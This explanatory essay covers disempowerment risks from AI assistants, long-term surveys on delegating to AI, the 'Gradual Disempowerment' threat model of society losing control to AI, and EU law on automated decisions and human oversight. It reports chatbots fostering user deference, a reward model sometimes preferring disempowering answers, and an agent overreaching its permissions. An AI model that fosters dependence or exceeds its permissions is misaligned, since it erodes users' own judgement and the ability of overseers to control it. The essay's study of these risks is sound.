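In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. *Disempowerment potential* is the risk that a conversation will push someone in one of these directions. The researchers borrowed the navigation example to explain what they do not count as disempowerment.

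Suppose a town wants to clear a forest for a building project. A chatbot could convince a resident that the forest is scrubland when it isn't. It could also talk her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that is not what she believes. Or she might know what she thinks but be busy, ask the chatbot to write to the council for her, and send a letter that does not express her view.

The researchers measured potential because they could see only the conversation, and usually not what the person believed or did afterwards. An automated system rated the conversations, so no one had to read users' private messages. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a day, one in a thousand would still be 10,000 a day.

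The risk was highest in personal matters such as relationships. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, including emojis, and were told how many hours to wait before sending them. Many seem to have sent these with little or no change. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Other users asked the chatbot for permission to make everyday decisions.

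Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations during that period, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers do not claim that the models caused the increase. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started giving feedback.

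A change in who gives feedback could raise the overall rate by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of personal conversations and 1% of technical ones carry a risk. If personal conversations make up 20% of the feedback, the overall rate is 1.8%. If they grow to 40%, the rate rises to 2.6%, even though neither kind has become riskier. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether they become more deferential with use, but these data consist of separate conversations.

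Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. People usually rate an answer before they have sent the message or acted on the advice, so a high rating doesn't rule out later regret. The researchers acknowledge that high ratings could also mean some people simply like being told what to do. In either case, a company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could encourage deference without intending to. The researchers found that even a scoring model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

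### Willingness to delegate over ten months

A study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months found that they became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to share information with it, according to the summary of a podcast episode from WRKdefined. The decline was pronounced for personal matters, while willingness to use AI for professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, or saw it as more human, were more willing to delegate. The overall decline suggests that familiarity with AI does not make people more deferential to it.

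The study is almost certainly by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* describes a project with six rounds of questions about delegating tasks and disclosing information to AI. The rounds took place every two months from September 2024 to July 2025, according to IWM's *Human Machine Communication (HMC)*.

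The podcast summary interprets the decline as *calibration*, meaning that people learned from experience what AI was good for. That fits the difference between professional and personal tasks, but people could also have lost interest as the novelty wore off, or read worrying news about AI. Calibration alone should have made people more willing to delegate the tasks that AI did well. Their willingness to use it for professional writing stayed stable, which is only weak support for that explanation.

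The panel also shrank from 1,007 people in the first round to 434 in the last, according to Ehrhardt's conference abstract about the project, *From Creepiness to Delegation*. If enthusiasts were more likely to leave, average willingness would fall even if nobody changed their mind. The true decline would be larger than it looked if people who had grown less keen on AI were more likely to leave. Researchers can check this by tracking only those who stayed, though those people may not be typical.

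Other evidence points towards more delegation. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cites recent long-term studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, 20% said that AI now did at least one task they had previously given to a colleague or contractor. A single survey can show how far delegation has gone, but not whether any individual's attitude has changed. People could also be delegating more at work while becoming more guarded about their private lives.

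People may not delegate the way they say they would. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much authority they would give AI agents in imagined everyday situations, and notes that the limits they set might shift after an agent had worked well or failed. Experienced Claude Code users, at least, let the agent act without approval more often than new users do.

Willingness to delegate to an AI is also different from willingness to disagree with it. Someone might stop asking a chatbot about her marriage and still accept every sentence it writes in her reports. She would appear more cautious in the panel's data, but she would be no more likely to catch an error in the work she still delegates. To measure willingness to disagree, researchers would need to give the same people wrong recommendations at intervals over many months, some with reasons and some without, and count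 how many they reject. Vigilance can fall within a single session, as it did among Anthropic's testers, but the longer studies did not measure whether it recovers by the next morning.

### From individuals to institutions

A person who defers too much can harm herself or her patients. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that society as a whole could lose control of its affairs without any AI seizing power. It starts by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can push back by striking, refusing to buy or refusing to obey.

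As AI becomes better and cheaper at these jobs, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of them. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that did not. A government that earned most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. These changes could also reinforce each other, for example if companies run by AI used their wealth to influence laws. The result could be permanent, even though each step might look sensible to whoever took it.

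This argument is mainly about competition, and would apply even if everyone stayed skilled and sceptical. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, connect it to individual habits. They expect that, before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly defer to the AI, the work will reflect its judgements more than theirs, even though a human name is on it.

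When people screened health innovations, GPT-4's reasons led them to reject more projects, which shows on a small scale how this could happen. If most charities and investors screened proposals with similar models and followed their recommendations, the models' criteria would determine which projects got money, even though each organisation could truthfully say that a person had made every decision.

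Perhaps people will adapt before it goes that far. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses whether dependence on AI is an early sign of gradual disempowerment or will resolve itself, as adjustments to earlier technologies have. The panel of Americans gives some support to the second possibility, since people seem to have pulled back from AI most where it affected their own lives. People can also use AI to resist bad decisions, for instance by having it find the flaw in a refusal letter they would once have accepted.

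Adaptation is a good answer to the worry about habits but a weaker answer to the argument about competition. A manager who has learned exactly when to distrust an AI may still have to follow it if checking makes the company slower than its rivals. A stronger reply is that people don't need to be economically useful to have power. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to cut their pensions because retired people vote.

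Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on human workers, officials and police officers, some of whom would not go along with a government that cancelled elections. Nobody has seen how well voting rights hold up when a government can manage without such people. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether laws and elections can keep protecting people whose work nobody needs. Experiments on how individuals respond to an AI's reasons cannot settle that.

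## European rules on explanations and human decisions

European Union law lets people affected by an automated decision, such as refused borrowers, demand an explanation from the organisation that made it. It also requires that someone inside the organisation, such as a loan officer, be able to oversee the system and step in.

Two European laws address both explanations and human decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs the use of personal data. The AI Act, passed in 2024, has its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and AI in some products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices.

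| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for an automated decision | The person it concerns | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same organisation | The same person | No solely automated decision with serious effects, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, which develops the system | The deployer, which uses it | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output |
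| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand, override and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

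Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, but it sets no standard for how many errors they should catch.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 clearly requires software to show a reason with each recommendation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, read a draft of Article 13 as requiring transparency but not necessarily an explanation as computer scientists use the term. So a hospital could probably show reasons selectively, as Khanna and colleagues proposed, without breaking the Act.

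### Duties in force in December 2026

Articles 13 and 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

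Our emergency doctor's software probably falls under the 2028 date, because diagnostic software is normally a medical device. The European Commission may limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to some products if other EU safety laws protect people at least as well.

It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Act will cover high-risk systems on the market before then only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, these rules mean that people cannot yet use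 Article 86 and that a private lender could keep an unchanged system outside it indefinitely. A court might read the rules more generously, since the Act already lists the uses that count as high-risk.

Even then, Article 86 will not help the doctor's patients, because it covers the listed sensitive uses and not medical devices as such.

One duty relevant to human control already applies, but the European Union weakened it in July. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

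For now, people therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The GDPR may change too, because in 2025 the Commission proposed amending it, including Article 22, as part of a wider package. The parts of the package that do not concern the AI Act are still in the legislative process, and usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecasts agreement in the first half of 2027.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

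SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden.

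The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, whether calculating a score already counts as an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU ruled that it does in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*.

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The judges held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

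The judges also wanted applicants to be able to enforce their right to information about how SCHUFA calculated their score. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have that information.

The judgment allows credit scores like this one only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether an exception covered it.

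### Showing who made the decision

*SCHUFA* suggests that a person placed between the score and the outcome does not necessarily make the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says that any humans involved followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. This fits the idea of decision control, since an officer who would accept any score has no control over the decision.

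The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's score was a decision, but it did not rule that bank employees never make one. It also did not examine how those employees worked. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied instead on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores. Such a bank can explain those scores, so the gap that worried the judges would not arise. But the judges' broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved. If that reading applies within a single organisation, a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow the software's diagnosis might be making automated decisions too.

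In a future case, someone would have to prove how strongly people follow a score. The simplest evidence is how often they agree with it, but this can mislead because a bank officer may refuse an applicant with a low score for another reason, such as three unpaid loans on the application. The table below compares two banks whose officers agree with low scores equally often.

| Invented figures, 1,000 applicants with low scores | Bank A | Bank B |
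|---|---|---|
| Refused when officers see the score | 970 | 970 |
| Refused when officers do not see it | 940 | 500 |
| Extra refusals due to the score | 30 | 470 |

Officers at Bank A would have refused nearly all these people anyway, while at Bank B the score accounts for almost half of the refusals. To tell the banks apart, a regulator could ask officers to decide a random sample of applications without the score. It could also show different officers the same application with different scores, much as researchers add hints to the questions they give a language model.

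Existing records can also show how much a score affects decisions, without an experiment. If a bank treats scores below 50 as too low, people who score 49 and 51 should be nearly identical in everything else. If the bank refuses 95% of people with 49 and 30% of people with 51, the score, or a rule based on it, must cause most of that difference. This method covers only people near the cut-off.

None of these tests directly measures whether officers would catch a wrong score. An officer might reasonably give a lot of weight to scores that are usually accurate and still notice when one includes a stranger's debts. A bank could check this by planting such mistakes in test applications and counting how many its officers find. The count would also be harder to fake than a low rate of agreement with the scores, which a bank could achieve by telling officers to override some at random.

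An applicant could not run any of these tests, because the bank has the records. But under the GDPR, organisations must be able to show that they process personal data lawfully, and data protection authorities can demand the information they need to check this. A bank that claims its officers really make the decisions should therefore be ready to provide evidence.

A test based on agreement in "almost all cases" would also miss a good deal of AI influence. The screeners of health innovations overrode GPT-4 often enough that they would probably count as making their own decisions, even though its advice and reasons led them to reject more submissions. Article 86 is useful here because it covers decisions a person makes "on the basis of" an AI's output, even if the person also thinks about the case. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited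 practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it covers fewer decisions as more of them count as automated under *SCHUFA*.

### What a meaningful explanation must contain

*SCHUFA* helped to settle who has to explain a score, and a later Austrian case concerned what they have to explain. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy.

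The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK about the logic involved, but the agency objected that this was a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency, which had told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then took the city to court.

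The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

There was good reason to want a check. The information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit. If that was true, it could not explain why she had been refused a €10 contract.

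The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much information the agency had to disclose, whether CK had to be able to verify that information, and how to handle trade secrets. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The agency had to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how.

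Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because few people could understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation*, for example "you would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years".

The judges based this on the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

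"Actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful, in the sense used for AI explanations. A plausible account of CK's finances would not be enough, even if every fact in it were true. Yet she could not easily tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one, because the judges did not entitle her to everything on the expert's list. If a company claims that part of the information is a trade secret, it must show that part to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. CK gets an explanation she can read, but the authority or court may be the one with the information needed to check it.

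### Oversight that people cannot provide

Ben Green argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the rules legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of asking whether to use the system at all. The overseer also tends to get the blame when something goes wrong.

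Much of the evidence on AI advice supports him. Anthropic's testers could reject any command, but they approved most of the dangerous ones. A provider might satisfy Article 14 with a reject button and a warning about automation bias in the manual, but there is little reason to think these measures would have helped the testers much.

The GDPR can also give companies a reason to add token oversight. A lender whose software refuses applicants automatically needs an exception under Article 22, but if it adds an officer to the process, it can argue that the article does not apply. *SCHUFA* makes that argument harder, but only if someone can show that the officer has little influence on the decision.

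Green proposes that before governments adopt an algorithm, they justify using one and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. This seems right, and one way to get that evidence is to plant errors and check whether people catch them. The requirement would not rule out human oversight everywhere, since people in Yan's experiment blocked most of an agent's overreach.

Explanations partly answer Green, because they let someone other than the overseer find the mistake. A refused loan applicant has one decision to check instead of hundreds, and she knows, for example, whether she missed a payment. If she suspects discrimination, she also has good reason to ask for an explanation, whereas a loan officer may avoid learning the reasons to protect a bonus. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people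 cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they do not know the reasons. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, likewise describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court.

A complaint can also make the officer more careful. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only if at least about 11% of answers were wrong. If 5% of all refusals are wrong but 40% of the contested ones are, the officer has reason to check only the contested ones.

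Contesting a decision corrects only mistakes that someone notices and wants to correct. People who are wrongly given a loan do not contest it. Applicants may also find a fluent reason as convincing as doctors and students do, and give up when they should have complained. Contesting can also be slow. The CJEU ruled on CK's €10 phone contract more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour.

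### Choosing a convenient explanation

The company that has to explain a decision may not want the applicant to contest it. Bordt and colleagues distinguish *cooperative* situations, in which both sides want a useful explanation, from *adversarial* ones, in which their interests conflict. They give the example of a company that develops skin cancer software with doctors as cooperative, and a bank that refuses a loan as adversarial. (Even the first may be less cooperative than it looks, since a software company benefits when doctors find its advice convincing.)

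They mainly argue that post-hoc explanations of a complex model are ambiguous, because different methods and settings can give different explanations of the same decision and there is no agreed standard for deciding which one is true. A bank can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and an outsider may be unable to tell.

Suppose a bank's model approves people who score at least 60 points, and an applicant scores 52. She would gain the 8 points she needs if she earned €8,000 more a year, had lived at her address for two more years, or were a man. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with a higher income, and so hide the fact that it penalises women.

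Explanations of the same decision can also conflict. SHAP, the method in the loan experiment, measures each factor against a comparison group. Suppose every €1,000 of income adds one point to an applicant's score, and she earns €30,000. Compared with all applicants, who earn €40,000 on average, her income lowered her score by 10 points. Compared with refused applicants, who earn €25,000 on average, it raised her score by 5. Both calculations are correct, so a bank could use the first to blame her income or the second to draw attention away from it.

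Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in adversarial situations. Testing an explanation shows at best that it is consistent with the decision, and an examiner with access to the model would do better to test the model's decisions directly. If society is unwilling to give companies this much discretion, they argue, it should forbid complex models for such decisions and require models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

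They wrote this before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which limits a company's choices somewhat. Applicants must be able to understand which of their data the company used, so the bank in the example could not mention income but leave out sex. It could still use a proxy for sex, such as part-time work, and no single explanation would reveal the pattern.

An explanation can still be worth having even if the company chose it carefully, because it commits the company to a claim that others can test. The credit agency never gave CK a good explanation, but the one it did give described her as a good credit risk, and this contradiction helped convince the Vienna court that something was wrong. Bordt and colleagues say that direct tests of a model are more reliable, but a regulator has to know which models to test. It can learn this partly from complaints by people whose explanations do not make sense.
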